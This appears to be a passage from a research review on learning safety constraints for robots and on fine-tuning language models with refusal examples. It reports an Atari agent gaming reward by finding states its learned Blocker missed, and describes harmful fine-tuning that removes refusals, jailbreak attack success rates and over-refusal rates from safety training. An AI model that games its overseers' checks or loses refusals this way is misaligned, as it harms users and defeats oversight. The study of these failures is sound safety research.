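Zhang and colleagues proved that if the demonstrator is optimal and the predictions are exact, every version kept in step 4 must break the rule somewhere, because otherwise the demonstrator would have done better to choose it. In practice the predictions are not exact, so the researchers checked the synthetic violations against the true rules of five walking tasks. In each task, between 92% and 100% of the synthetic violations entered a forbidden state.

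This is encouraging, but the forbidden states were predictions, so the check doesn't show that a real robot would have reached them. The alterations are also large. Commands run from −1 to 1 and the random changes have a standard deviation of 2, which pushes more than 60% of the altered commands to −1 or 1. The network that predicts the results was trained only on expert behaviour, and Zhang and colleagues list its accuracy away from the demonstrations as a limitation.

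#### Results in mazes

In each of four simulated mazes, Counterfactual KKT had about 30,000 recorded steps of safe movement. The comparison methods had the same recordings and another 7,000 steps that might include violations. Zhang and colleagues scored each method by the overlap between the predicted and true unsafe areas, dividing the area in both by the area in either. Counterfactual KKT averaged 0.71, ICSDICE averaged 0.43, and SMODICE, an imitation method they adapted for the test, averaged 0.38.

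For every method, the predicted unsafe area was the 15% of the maze that the method rated most unsafe. The score therefore measures how well a method located the forbidden places, but not whether it could estimate their size.

Zhang and colleagues then used the learned maps to plan routes for the robot. It spent 4% to 9% of its time in forbidden areas with maps from Counterfactual KKT and 14% to 21% with maps from ICSDICE. Even with the true map, it spent up to 6% of its time there because the controller cut corners along the route.

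#### Results with walking robots

Five harder tasks used simulated walking robots with hidden limits on speed, position or joint movement. The constraint learner had 50 demonstrations for each task, or about 50,000 steps. The comparison methods also had 200,000 steps of mixed behaviour. The figures are the average numbers of violating steps in a 1,000-step test:

| Task | Hidden limit | ICSDICE | Counterfactual KKT | Counterfactual KKT with an estimated reward |
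|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | forward speed | 87.5 | 2.8 | 7.1 |
| BlockedAnt | joint speeds | 82.3 | 15.3 | 89.4 |
| BlockedHopper | foot angle | 110.6 | 17.6 | 65.1 |
| HalfCheetah | position | 83.0 | 54.3 | 133.5 |
| Walker | forward speed | 170.1 | 74.3 | 138.0 |

With the true reward, Counterfactual KKT had fewer violations than ICSDICE in all five tasks. The improvement was large for Ant, but for HalfCheetah it was small compared with the variation between runs (54 ± 49 against 83 ± 59). The walker still broke its speed limit on about 7% of steps, which would be poor for a rule that allows no violations.

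Although the constraint was learned only from safe demonstrations, the policies in the table were also trained on other data. To make the comparison fair, Zhang and colleagues trained every method's final policy on the mixed recordings, after removing the steps that the method's learned constraint marked as unsafe.

Neither half of Counterfactual KKT works well by itself. When the constraint was trained only on synthetic violations, it rejected every step of the mixed recordings in all five tasks. Training it with only the KKT conditions usually made it too permissive. In the Ant task, where 77% of steps were safe, this version accepted 99% of steps and the full method accepted 68%. Across the five tasks, the full method's acceptance rate differed from the actual share of safe steps by 12 percentage points on average, compared with 23 for the KKT conditions alone and 53 for the synthetic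 violations alone.

### When the learner does not know the reward

All these methods depend on knowing the demonstrator's goal. If the courier walks round the courtyard to stay in the shade, a learner that assumes the courier wants to save time will wrongly treat the courtyard as forbidden.

When Zhang and colleagues replaced the true reward with a neural network's estimate, violations rose in every task (last column of the table above), and in BlockedAnt and HalfCheetah they exceeded those of ICSDICE. The KKT conditions use the slope of the reward, meaning how quickly it changes as the robot moves, and a network can predict rewards accurately while getting their slopes wrong. Also training the network to match the true slopes reduced violations in all five tasks, for example from 133.5 to 51.1 in HalfCheetah. But developers who do not know the reward would not know its slopes either, so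 they could not use this remedy.

Lindner and colleagues avoid the problem with CoCoRL, which allows only mixtures of demonstrated behaviour and so does not need the demonstrators' rewards. They tested it in 2024 on grids of 100 cells, where rules limited how often a robot could visit ten of the cells. CoCoRL's policies were safe throughout and got closer to the best safe policy as it received more demonstrations. Methods that modelled the demonstrations with rewards and penalties produced unsafe policies, even when they were given each demonstrator's true reward.

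In the driving simulation, a car had to cross a four-way junction. CoCoRL needed about 200 demonstrations to drive well. With fewer, the set of permitted mixtures was sometimes so small that the program couldn't find any policy inside it, and the car stopped before the junction and stayed there. This is safe in the simulation, but a car that stops for no visible reason can be a hazard on a real road. Crashes also lowered the reward, and the penalty-based methods usually avoided them, but these methods ignored speed limits and safe distances when they conflicted with the goal.

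The demonstrations given to CoCoRL showed only left and right turns, but the constraints it learned from them let the car drive straight on safely. An idealised imitation method, which could only repeat one of the demonstrated policies, did much worse at this. However, the researchers had given CoCoRL a list of features that already included crashing and leaving the road.

### When the demonstrator is not optimal

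People do not always take the best permitted route. If a person walks 100 m when a permitted 95 m route exists, a learner that assumes people always choose the best one will conclude that the 95 m route is forbidden.

Chou and colleagues allowed for this in their 2018 experiment, in which people steered a simulated car around a box and between trees. They assumed that any route with a cost below 90% of the demonstration's was certainly unsafe. Between 90% and 100%, the assumed probability fell steadily to zero, so a route at 95% had an even chance of being unsafe. The learned map had the largest error in the paper. The 90% threshold was also an assumption, and a careless driver might take a route so inefficient that a safe one would fall below it. Their 2019 paper instead lets the learner discard some of the supposed violations and look for the constraint that explains as many of the rest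 as possible.

Kim and colleagues added random noise to their expert's actions. The learner no longer recovered the exact limits on speed and position, but its policy earned more reward than the noisy expert and was equally safe. An inexact constraint can be good enough for the task it was learned on, but it may be less reliable on a new task that takes the robot to places where the learned and true limits differ.

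Yang and Sibai train safety filters from demonstrations, assuming that the expert follows a known controller except where that would be unsafe. If the expert departs from the controller for some other reason, the learner treats the states the expert skipped as forbidden and becomes too cautious. In four simulated systems, including a pendulum and a quadrotor, their filters performed about as well as filters trained with the true safety labels. But the demonstrations came from a program that combined the same controller with a correct filter, so the assumption was guaranteed to hold.

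In the aisle example, a person's caution affects the KKT estimate. If the real limit is 7 m but the person prefers to stop half a metre before it, the learner will put the limit at 6.5 m. More demonstrations by the same person will reinforce the error.

### Moving a constraint to a different robot

A car travelling at 20 m/s needs 25 m to stop if it brakes at 8 m/s², and 50 m if it brakes at 4 m/s². At 30 m from a wall, the car with strong brakes can still stop, but the one with weak brakes will hit the wall. A safe driver of the car with weak brakes will therefore never be 30 m from a wall at that speed. From this driver's demonstrations alone, a learner can't tell whether the rule is "do not hit the wall" or "do not be within 50 m of the wall at 20 m/s".

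Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) proved in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that an ideal learner recovers a set larger than the obstacle, called the backward reachable tube. The tube contains every state from which no action by a particular robot can guarantee that it avoids failure. An expert who avoids the obstacle must also avoid the tube, so both rules produce the same best behaviour. The proof assumes that the expert visits every state outside the tube, so the tube is the only region the expert never enters. A few real demonstrations would also leave many safe states unvisited.

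Qadri and colleagues checked the result with two simulated cars and about 200 demonstrations for each. Both cars had to avoid the same round obstacle, but one could change its speed and direction about twice as strongly as the other. The learned unsafe set was larger for the less agile car, and for both cars it resembled the tube that a separate program calculated from the true obstacle. Many earlier studies used agile robots, whose tubes are hardly larger than the obstacles, so the learner seemed to have found the obstacle itself.

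A constraint learned from the car with weak brakes would force the car with strong brakes to stay 50 m from the wall at 20 m/s, when 25 m is enough. In a tight workspace, the extra margin could leave the new robot with no permitted route.

Transfer in the other direction depends on how the new robot uses the constraint. The constraint from the car with strong brakes allows a distance of 30 m at 20 m/s. A planner with a correct model of the weak brakes would still start braking at 50 m, because braking later would carry the car into forbidden states. But a filter that only checked whether the current state was allowed would accept 30 m, and the car would crash.

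Qadri and colleagues argue that even a planner would be too cautious here, unless the original robot was agile enough to avoid failure from any safe state. This does not follow from their assumption that the more agile robot's tube lies inside the less agile robot's. From any state outside its own tube, the less agile robot can stay outside that tube indefinitely, and therefore outside the smaller one too. The planner loses nothing by avoiding both tubes. Their transfer results are mathematical, and they did not transfer a constraint from one car to the other in the simulations.

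One suggestion is to learn a constraint from each of several robots that move differently, then forbid only the states that all the constraints forbid. This should bring the result closer to the true obstacle, but it requires demonstrations from every robot.

They also suggest learning from features that do not depend on how the robot moves, and CoCoRL's experiments partly support this. Lindner and colleagues learned constraints on a grid where the robot sometimes moved at random, then used them on a grid where it always moved as intended. They also learned driving constraints among cautious drivers and tested them among aggressive ones. CoCoRL stayed safe in both cases, but the imitation method became unsafe. CoCoRL limits totals such as how often the car crashes or leaves the road. Those limits mean the same thing in both environments, whereas repeating the same actions can produce different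 totals.

### Demonstrations made by programs

The demonstrators in the experiments on Counterfactual KKT, CoCoRL, multi-task learning, safety filters and reachable tubes were computer programs. Most optimised a known reward while obeying the true constraint, as the learning methods assume demonstrators do. They also obeyed the same rule every time, so the experiments can't show how well the methods would work with several people who have different ideas of a safe distance.

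These experiments used no hand labels because no person judged anything. It is hard to estimate how much human work would replace 50 demonstrations by a program. A person might need many attempts to control a walking robot well enough to produce one good demonstration, and someone would have to check that each recording was safe.

The hidden rules, such as a maximum speed of 0.5, were also simple enough for an engineer to write in one line. Researchers need rules like these to count violations exactly, but an engineer who could write a rule would not need demonstrations to teach it. The simulations do not test whether demonstrations can teach rules that are harder to write and score, such as how close a robot may hold a knife to different people.

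## Robot experiments with human corrections, rankings and failure labels

People can also tell a robot directly what is unacceptable. They can rank recordings from best to worst, push the robot's arm away from danger, block an action before it happens, or mark pictures that show a failure. The robot then depends less on assumptions about why a demonstrator chose one route over another. But someone has to notice trouble in time or let it happen, which can take more effort or do more damage than recording safe behaviour.

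### Ranking groups of demonstrations

A person who can't say exactly where a forbidden area begins may be able to sort recordings into good, bad and very bad. In *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, Papadimitriou and Brown infer constraints from such groups. Every recording in a better group counts as preferred to every recording in a worse one, so sorting 180 recordings into three groups of 60 gives 10,800 comparisons from 180 judgements.

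The learner knows the reward for the task and looks for penalties that would explain the ranking. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for choices, which gives the probability that someone prefers run i to run j as

P(i ≻ j) = e^(βR_i) / (e^(βR_i) + e^(βR_j)),

where R is a run's average reward per step, including penalties, and β measures how consistently people choose the better run. The program starts with a random guess about which features carry a penalty and how large each penalty is. It then changes one part of the guess at a time. It keeps every change that makes the ranking more probable and occasionally keeps one that doesn't, so that it can escape from a poor guess.

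A ranking gives the order of the groups but not the distance between them. If β is 1, a difference of 3 in average reward gives a 95% chance of the right preference, and a difference of 6 raises it only to 99.8%. Training therefore does little to separate a disastrous run clearly from a merely bad one. To correct this, Papadimitriou and Brown subtract a margin from the better run's score. With a margin of 3, a difference of 3 gives only an even chance, and reaching 95% takes a difference of 6. To set the margins, someone has to say roughly how the gaps compare, for instance that "very bad" is four times as far from "bad" as "bad" is from "good".

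In two simulated walking tasks, the robots were not supposed to go further than 8 or 10 units along a track, depending on the task. With 100 good and 100 bad runs, the method's estimate of the limit was typically off by about 0.3 units in one task and 0.4 in the other. An earlier method, given 200 good runs instead, was off by about 8 and 10 units because it placed the limits near the robots' starting points.

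In these experiments, programs produced the runs and no person ranked them. The researchers took the margins from the true penalties, so the groups were more consistent than groups made by people would probably be. The method also learns a penalty, which a large enough reward can outweigh. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) later made a similar comparison, but used vision-language models, which take both pictures and text, instead of people to pick the safer of two robot states.

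### Correcting a robot as it moves

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback*, did test their method on people. A correction tells the robot which way to go, such as up or left, but not how far. The robot uses model predictive control, which means that it plans a short stretch ahead, carries out the first step and plans again. Each plan minimises

B = J − γ ln(−g),

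where J is the cost of doing the task badly and γ sets the weight of the safety term. The function g is negative where the robot may go and zero at the boundary, so the safety term grows without limit as a plan approaches the boundary.

The learner must find the weights of the features that make up g. It assumes that a person's correction would lower B if g had the right weights, so it discards every set of weights with which the correction would not lower B. Its next guess is the centre of the remaining possibilities. With two unknown weights, each correction removes at least half of the possibilities, and with r weights it removes at least 1/r of them. For a simulated pendulum with two weights, this guarantees an answer after about 17 corrections. The same precision with ten weights could take more than 500. In the simulations, the pendulum needed 12 corrections on average, compared with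 240 for a method that also used the size of each correction.

Fifteen people from Arizona State University then taught three tasks:

| Task | Trials | Successful | Corrections per successful trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated drone flying through a gate | 150 | 89% | 15.7 |
| Simulated arm reaching through a slot | 150 | 89% | 16.5 |
| Real arm pouring water into a sink | 75 | 84% | 6.9 |

For the real task, participants pushed the arm by hand while it carried a watering pot past the sink. The researchers sealed the nozzle during teaching so that mistakes wouldn't spill water, and opened it once the participant was satisfied. A trial succeeded if more than 50 g of water reached the sink. That criterion doesn't count water that landed elsewhere, so the 84% success rate doesn't measure how often the robot avoided spills.

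Wrong corrections caused most of the failures. If someone presses "up" by mistake, the learner may discard the correct weights, and later corrections can't restore them. Xie and colleagues suggest allowing some tolerance before discarding any weights, but left this for future work. The method can detect when its original range of weights did not include the correct ones, because its guesses then drift to the edge of the range.

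The drone also learned only the top edge of the gate, because all its targets were above the opening and people therefore mostly corrected it near that edge. Xie and colleagues expect the drone to fail if its next target is below the gate. More corrections on the same targets would not fix this.

### Blocking dangerous actions

A person can also stop each dangerous action before it takes effect. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested this with programs learning to play Atari games. Two of the researchers watched a slowed-down game for about four and a half hours, blocked any action that would cause a "catastrophe" and substituted a safe one. A classifier called the Blocker learned from their decisions and then took over for 12 to 24 more hours at full speed.

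In Pong, the researchers defined a catastrophe as the player's paddle going near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, the catastrophe was shooting one's own barriers. The Blocker prevented every catastrophe in both games. The Pong Blocker even worked on a program that had previously been trained with rewards for entering the forbidden zone.

Penalising catastrophes without blocking them was less reliable. The Pong program learned to avoid the forbidden zone, but as training continued it forgot the penalty and had to enter the zone again to relearn it. It still attempted a catastrophe about once in 100 games. When the researchers turned off learning and made the program always choose its preferred action, the attempts stopped.

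Road Runner was harder. The catastrophe was dying on the first level, but a program that died at the right moment could repeat part of that level and earn more points than on the next one. The Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the program learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker did not detect the danger there, probably because that position looked unlike its training examples, and deaths rose almost to the level of a program with no oversight.

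The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting labelling mistakes in the 20,000 training frames, a short time compared with the original hours of watching. Retraining the Blocker on the corrected labels cut the death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. The aim had been to have no deaths, but the new rate still amounts to 1,000 deaths in ten million frames.

Later researchers have used human takeovers to train real robots. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), a method called RLIF treats the start of a takeover as a negative reward, so the robot can learn from it even if the person's correction is poor. Another method, ThriftyDAgger, uses novelty and risk to decide when a takeover is needed. In most such systems, an operator still has to watch the robot and choose the corrections. *UniIntervene++* gives both tasks to a learned agent and keeps the person as a backup.

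### Labelling pictures of failures

The spill filter by Nakamura and colleagues doesn't need a person to intervene at the right moment. It uses a world model, a neural network that condenses camera images into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts how each action will change those numbers. The classifier trained on labelled images scores these latent states, so the program can search the world model's predictions for dangerous actions without causing more spills.

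It gives each latent state z a value,

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max_a V(z′)},

where ℓ(z) is the classifier's score, which is negative for a failure, and z′ is the predicted state after action a. Suppose the bag is still full and ℓ is 1, but even the best action leads to a state with a value of −0.5. Then V is −0.5 as well, which means that a spill is already unavoidable. The filter overrides an action when the predicted next value is too low.

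This calculation reduces the number of human labels needed, because people have to mark only the failures they can see. In a simulated task with blocks that could topple, the classifier flagged the image at step 28, when the blocks had fallen, but the value had already turned negative at step 14, when they began to tip.

For the real robot, Nakamura and colleagues recorded 1,000 runs of random movements, 150 in which the robot picked up a bag of Skittles without spilling any, and 150 in which it spilled some. They labelled the images by hand. The cameras took 15 images a second, so there were far more images than runs. But because spilled sweets stay on the table, a person could label a whole run by marking the first image that shows one there.

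A deliberately careless controller spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills involved a single sweet. This is a clear improvement, but with so few runs the true spill rate with the filter could be anywhere from about 8% to 55%. A careful controller spilled one sweet in 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter did not make it worse at the task.

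The filter also prevented spills when the Skittles bag was a different colour and when the tablecloth was black. It failed with Classic and Peanut M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. A large pretrained vision network supplied the description of each image and probably recognised the bags as similar, but the part of the world model that predicts movement was trained only on the 1,300 runs with one kind of bag.

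Developers can also use labels at different stages of training. Mootz and colleagues explain that developers can train a classifier on top of a finished world model, include the labels when they train the world model itself, or use the labels to train a separate image encoder. The first approach works only if the world model has kept the information needed to tell, say, an open bag from a sealed one.

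### Failures missing from the recordings

A world model can be badly wrong about failures that are missing from its training data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a simulated car heading into a forbidden area that was missing from the training data. The world model predicted that the car would suddenly jump to a safe place, so a filter using that prediction would let the car continue.

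The UNISafe filter treats unfamiliar situations as failures. Several small networks predict the next latent state, and if their predictions differ too much, the filter steers the robot back to familiar behaviour. The researchers set the threshold using recordings held back from training, 30 of them for the real robot. This puts a statistical limit on how often the filter mistakes a familiar situation for an unfamiliar one, but not on how many new hazards it misses.

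In simulation, a robot had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. Seo and colleagues ran 1,000 tests of each filter:

| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Labelled failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Successful runs only, avoiding the unfamiliar | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| Labelled failures and avoiding the unfamiliar | 72% | 20% | 8% |

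A filter that avoided the unfamiliar worked about as well as one that learned from labelled failures, and a filter that did both worked better than either. The combined filter also overrode many more actions, 38% compared with 7% for the filter that used only labelled failures.

In the hardware test, the robot had to remove a block from a Jenga tower without knocking it down. The training data were 720 runs, 90 of which failed. When the researchers replayed 50 recordings that had ended in a collapse, the tower fell less often with UNISafe than with the earlier filter. *When World Models Lie* (2026) adds a way to adjust the filter when the world model's predictions turn out to be wrong, and tests it on a simulated car and a simulated arm.

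### What failures cost to collect

| Input | Who supplied it | Amount | What one input shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked groups | Programs | 180 to 200 runs | This run is better than those in a worse group |
| Directional corrections | 15 participants | 7 to 17 per successful trial | Safer behaviour lies this way |
| Blocked actions | Two of the researchers | About 4.5 hours per game | This action is unacceptable here |
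| Labelled images of spills | The researchers | 1,300 runs, 150 with deliberate spills | This picture shows a failure |

The corrections only had to set the weights in a formula that the researchers had already designed, whereas the 1,300 runs also had to teach the world model how a bag of sweets moves. The table therefore doesn't show that corrections are a hundred times more efficient than labelled images.

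Saunders and colleagues give a simple formula for the time a person must spend watching:

C = t × ρ × N,

where t is the time per observation, N is the number of catastrophes needed for training, and ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophe. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which comes to 4.4 hours. Once the program had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, ρ rose to about 100,000. Collecting the same 120 examples from that program would take 111 days without a break. A robot that is already fairly safe is therefore an expensive source of failure labels.

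Rare kinds of failure take even more human time to label, and they can make up most of a classifier's remaining errors. Suppose 2% of a robot's dangerous actions are of a kind missing from the labels. If a classifier catches 99% of the others and none of these, it misses about 3% of dangerous actions, and two-thirds of those misses are the rare kind. Labelling more of the common failures can remove at most the other third. At Pong's original rate, a person would have to watch for about 220 hours to see 120 examples of the rare kind. The problem is worse if the robot gains something by failing, because it may then seek out the cases that the classifier misses, as the Road Runner program did.

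Researchers can produce failures on purpose, but on real hardware someone has to clear up afterwards. Failures made up about 12% of the recordings in both the Skittles and Jenga experiments. In simulation, where resetting takes almost no effort, Tabbara and colleagues produced 5,000 runs and made sure that 89% contained a violation.

Nakamura and colleagues suggested that vision-language models could do the labelling. Tabbara and colleagues tested eleven such models on 250 simulated images of failures and 250 of safe states. The most accurate overall, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, identified 95% of the safe states but only 56% of the failures. RoboBrain2.0-32B identified 86% of the failures but also mislabelled 64% of the safe states as failures. Newer models may do better, but a filter trained on labels like these would learn that many failures are safe. Tabbara and colleagues instead trained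 their own filter on exact distances from the simulator.

That filter takes its rule as a sentence, such as "avoid the milk box", so a new rule may not need new failure labels. In a simulated grasping task using camera images, the filter reduced collisions from 76% to 46% of runs, but it also reduced task completion from 100% to 40%. In a separate test, the robot hit the object it had been told to avoid in 26% of runs when the object was familiar from training, and in 52% when it was new. *AnySafe* (2025) lets the user specify the forbidden outcome with a picture instead, and its filter avoids states that resemble the picture more closely than a set threshold. One picture may be enough to specify a new failure, but the world model still has to predict which actions lead to it.

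## Fine-tuning experiments that vary the number of refusal examples

Writing a refusal example takes far less effort than making a robot spill a bag of sweets, so researchers can train many copies of a language model on different numbers of examples and compare the results. The models needed hundreds of examples in some of these experiments, but a single example was enough in one. Much of this difference comes from what the models had learned before the experiments began.

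### From 100 to 2,000 safety examples

In 2023, Bianchi and colleagues fine-tuned three base models (LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B), which had been pretrained but not trained as assistants. They added 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 safety examples, most of them refusals, to 20,000 general instructions with suitable answers. The results were similar for all three models.

A scoring model trained on human ratings graded the harm in each answer from 0 to 4. Harm began to fall with only 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 reduced it substantially. The extra training did not make the models noticeably less capable. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, LLaMA 7B scored 77.2% with no safety examples and 77.1% with 2,000.

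Over-refusal grew with the number of safety examples. With 2,000, the model gave overcautious replies to more than half of 50 harmless questions, such as how to kill weeds. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the training data had too few harmless requests that sound harmful. The test was small, and a result of 26 out of 50, for example, is compatible with a true rate from about 38% to 65%. Other projects might reach this level of over-refusal with more or fewer than 2,000 safety examples, because these made up 9% of this training set and the proportion may matter as much as the number.

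Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) drew safety examples from the same collection and also used 20,000 general instructions, but their model was Llama 2 7B. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* gives exact scores for seven sizes of safety set. The attack success rates below are for harmful requests reworded to get past a model's refusals.

| Safety examples | Harm score, random examples | Harm score, selected examples | Attack success, random examples | Attack success, selected examples |
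|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.37 | – | about 58% | – |
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.07 | 50.7% | 46.9% |
| 100 | 1.84 | 1.59 | 38.7% | 31.4% |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.19 | 27.4% | 20.4% |
| 250 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 14.4% | 11.9% |
| 350 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 10.5% | 9.8% |
| 500 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 7.1% | 6.3% |

Most of the improvement comes within the first 250 examples. Going from 500 random examples to 1,000 lowers attack success by only 1.6 percentage points, while over-refusal keeps rising.

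### Selecting examples by response type and harm category

The selected examples in the table are all refusals of harmful requests, spread evenly over categories of harm. Pham and colleagues chose this kind after sorting the collection into four kinds: refusals of harmful requests, safe answers to harmful requests, refusals of harmless requests, and answers to harmless requests. They added 50 random examples of one kind at a time, and refusals of harmful requests reduced harm the most. They then had a language model assign each example to categories of harm so that they could balance the sample.

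Selection helped most in the middle of the range. By interpolation between the table's rows, 150 selected examples did about as well as 200 random ones. At 1,000 examples the advantage was less than one percentage point, presumably because a random sample of that size already covers most categories. A classifier and a language model did the sorting, so it needed no new human labels, but it required a pool of 2,483 finished examples to select from.

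The paper's abstract reports a 41% reduction in harm from 0.05% more training data, but 0.05% is probably a decimal-point error for 0.5%. One of the selection methods Pham and colleagues tested cut the harm score by 41%, from 2.37 to 1.39, with 100 examples, which is 0.5% of the 20,000 instructions. Adding 0.05% would mean ten examples, and the smallest set they tested had 50.

### Restoring lost refusals with one example

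Fine-tuning a model for a specialised subject often makes its learned refusals less reliable, according to *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026). In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues looked for the least resource-intensive repair for companies that let customers fine-tune a model on their own data, which may include harmful material.

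They took models whose developers had already trained them to refuse, and fine-tuned each on 100 harmful questions with harmful answers. They then trained the damaged model on one refusal example, going over it ten times, which took a minute or two of computing. The example was a question about getting round security checks, followed by a brief apology and a reminder to follow guidelines. These are the attack success rates on 330 harmful requests:

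| Model | Original | After harmful fine-tuning | After one refusal example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

One refusal repaired the three models about as well when the researchers trained them on 1,000 harmful examples instead of 100, bringing them back to 0%, 17.0% and 10.6%. The refusal also worked when the harmful data contained the same question about security checks with a harmful answer.

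Harmless training data had also caused some damage. Teaching Llama 3 to summarise conversations raised its attack success rate from 1.5% to 30.9%, and training on the single refusal lowered it to zero without reducing the quality of the summaries.

Zero successes in 330 attempts rule out a success rate above about 0.9% on requests like these. But the repaired Mistral model still answered about one in six harmful requests, so restoring a model to its original standard does not make it safe if that standard was low.

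All three models also ended up below their original rates. On Mistral, for example, successful requests fell from about 78 to about 54. The training seems to have made the model somewhat stricter than it was at the start, so it is important to know whether it also refuses more harmless requests.

### The low-rank explanation

Zhang and colleagues explain their result by looking at the gradient, the set of changes to a model's weights that would make a desired answer more likely. Their argument goes as follows:

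1. For each layer of the model, calculate the gradient for one refusal example. This gives a large grid of numbers, G.
2. Split the grid into simple patterns of change, G = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, where each σ is the strength of one pattern. Mathematicians call this a singular value decomposition.
3. Work out how much of the gradient the strongest k patterns account for, by dividing the sum of their squared strengths by the sum for all patterns. If the strengths were 10, 3 and 1, the first pattern would account for 100/110, or 91%. In Llama 3, the strongest 20 patterns account for 92%. A grid like this, with only a few strong patterns, is approximately low-rank.
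4. Compare these patterns with those in the average gradient for the whole collection of refusals. On a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (complete overlap), three general refusals scored between 0.75 and 0.94, depending on the example and the model. Different refusals therefore push the model in much the same direction.
5. Apply only the strongest patterns to the damaged model. Twenty were enough to bring its refusals back to their earlier level.

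If this is right, a second refusal example adds little because it mostly repeats the first. Zhang and colleagues also report that the main directions are almost opposite to those of the harmful training, so a small change to the model can undo the damage.

The third step is weaker evidence than it looks. A single example's gradient in a layer cannot contain more patterns than the example has tokens (the pieces of words that a model processes). A short example about cooking would therefore also produce a gradient with few patterns. The published figures cover only safety examples, so they do not show that refusals produce unusually few patterns.

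The overlap in the fourth step is more informative, although some of it may come from stock phrases that refusals share, such as "I cannot". Another of the paper's experiments suggests that wording isn't the whole explanation. Its single example paired a request to be told something bad with the answer "I don't understand what you're asking for". That example cut attack success on Llama 3 from 95.5% to zero, even though the answer isn't a clear refusal.

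The paper also proves a theorem about speed. Under its assumptions, the number of training steps grows in proportion to

r × (ℓ/μ) × log((L₀ − L*) / ε),

where r is the effective number of directions that matter, ℓ and μ describe the shape of the training problem, L₀ is the error at the start, L* is the lowest possible error and ε is the tolerated gap. The number of weights in the model does not appear. This fits the experiments, in which Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights all recovered within ten passes over the example. But the error in this formula is the error on the training data. The theorem says how quickly a model learns to give one particular refusal, and it does not explain why the model then refuses hundreds of other requests.

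### How much the result depends on the example

The algorithm used the original safe model as a reference to pick the single example from 256 candidates. It looked for an example that would make the damaged model behave like the original on harmful requests while keeping what it had learned about its new task. A Llama 2 model that could already refuse had written the answers in all 256 candidates.

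Without the search, the result would have been less impressive but still good. Zhang and colleagues damaged Llama 2 7B until its attack success rate was 95.2%, then repaired separate copies with different refusals:

| Subject of the single refusal | Attack success afterwards |
|---|---|
| General (three examples) | 0.0%, 0.0% and 0.3% |
| Illegal activity | 0.6% |
| Privacy violation | 1.2% |
| Fraud | 3.0% |
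| Physical harm | 3.3% |
| Child abuse | 3.3% |
| Political campaigning | 5.8% |
| Adult content | 8.2% |
| Economic harm | 12.4% |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 12.4% |
| Personal financial advice | 15.2% |
| Malware | 16.4% |

Even the refusal about malware removed more than four-fifths of the successful attacks, and the 11 refusals on specific subjects left an average of 7.4%. Similarly, most of the pharmacy chain's sixty copies would have done fairly well, and the search would have found one that did very well. But the table has only one example for each specific subject, so it can't show whether malware is a poor subject or this refusal was just poorly worded.

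Fine-tuning GPT-4.1, one of OpenAI's commercial models, with ten refusal examples reduced attack success from 96.4% to zero. OpenAI's fine-tuning service does not accept fewer than ten examples, so nobody knows whether one would have been enough. For Llama, Mistral and Qwen, adding more refusal examples did little for safety and lowered performance on the task the model had just learned.

The main gap in the evidence concerns over-refusal. Zhang and colleagues tested the repaired models on database queries, mathematics, summaries and general knowledge, and found almost no loss. This shows that the models do not refuse everything, but few of the questions sound dangerous, so the tests could miss over-refusal. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that, for a related set of repairs, similar task scores do not show how often a model refuses difficult harmless requests.

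The appendices to *Safety at One Shot* do not test the model on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones either. They do mention over-refusal in the experiment that applied the strongest patterns directly. The model kept its task performance when the researchers multiplied the correction by between 1.0 and 1.2, but above about 1.2 it began to reject harmless requests and its performance fell quickly. Without a test on harmless requests that look harmful, it is hard to know whether ordinary training on one example stays within this narrow safe range.

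### Refusal recovery and first-time teaching

The experiments in *Safety at One Shot* test refusal recovery, which means restoring refusals that a model once had and lost. All the models had been through safety training, so the experiments do not show that one example can teach refusal to a model that has never learned it.

A question about getting round security checks contains no information about fraud, adult content or counterfeit money, so a learner with no other knowledge could not tell from it which of those subjects to refuse. If the repaired model refuses them all, the information must have come from somewhere else, most plausibly from the earlier safety training, which the harmful fine-tuning had overridden without erasing. The example whose answer only expressed confusion fits this explanation, since it could hardly have taught the model anything about what is harmful.

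The closest thing to a direct comparison comes from Pham and colleagues, who gave the same numbers of safety examples to the base version of Llama 3 and to Llama 3 Instruct, which its developer had already trained as an assistant. Each model also received the 20,000 general instructions. These are the harm scores:

| Safety examples | Llama 3 base | Llama 3 Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| 50 random | 2.09 | 1.28 |
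| 50 selected | 2.00 | 1.14 |
| 100 random | 1.80 | 0.83 |
| 100 selected | 1.57 | 0.70 |

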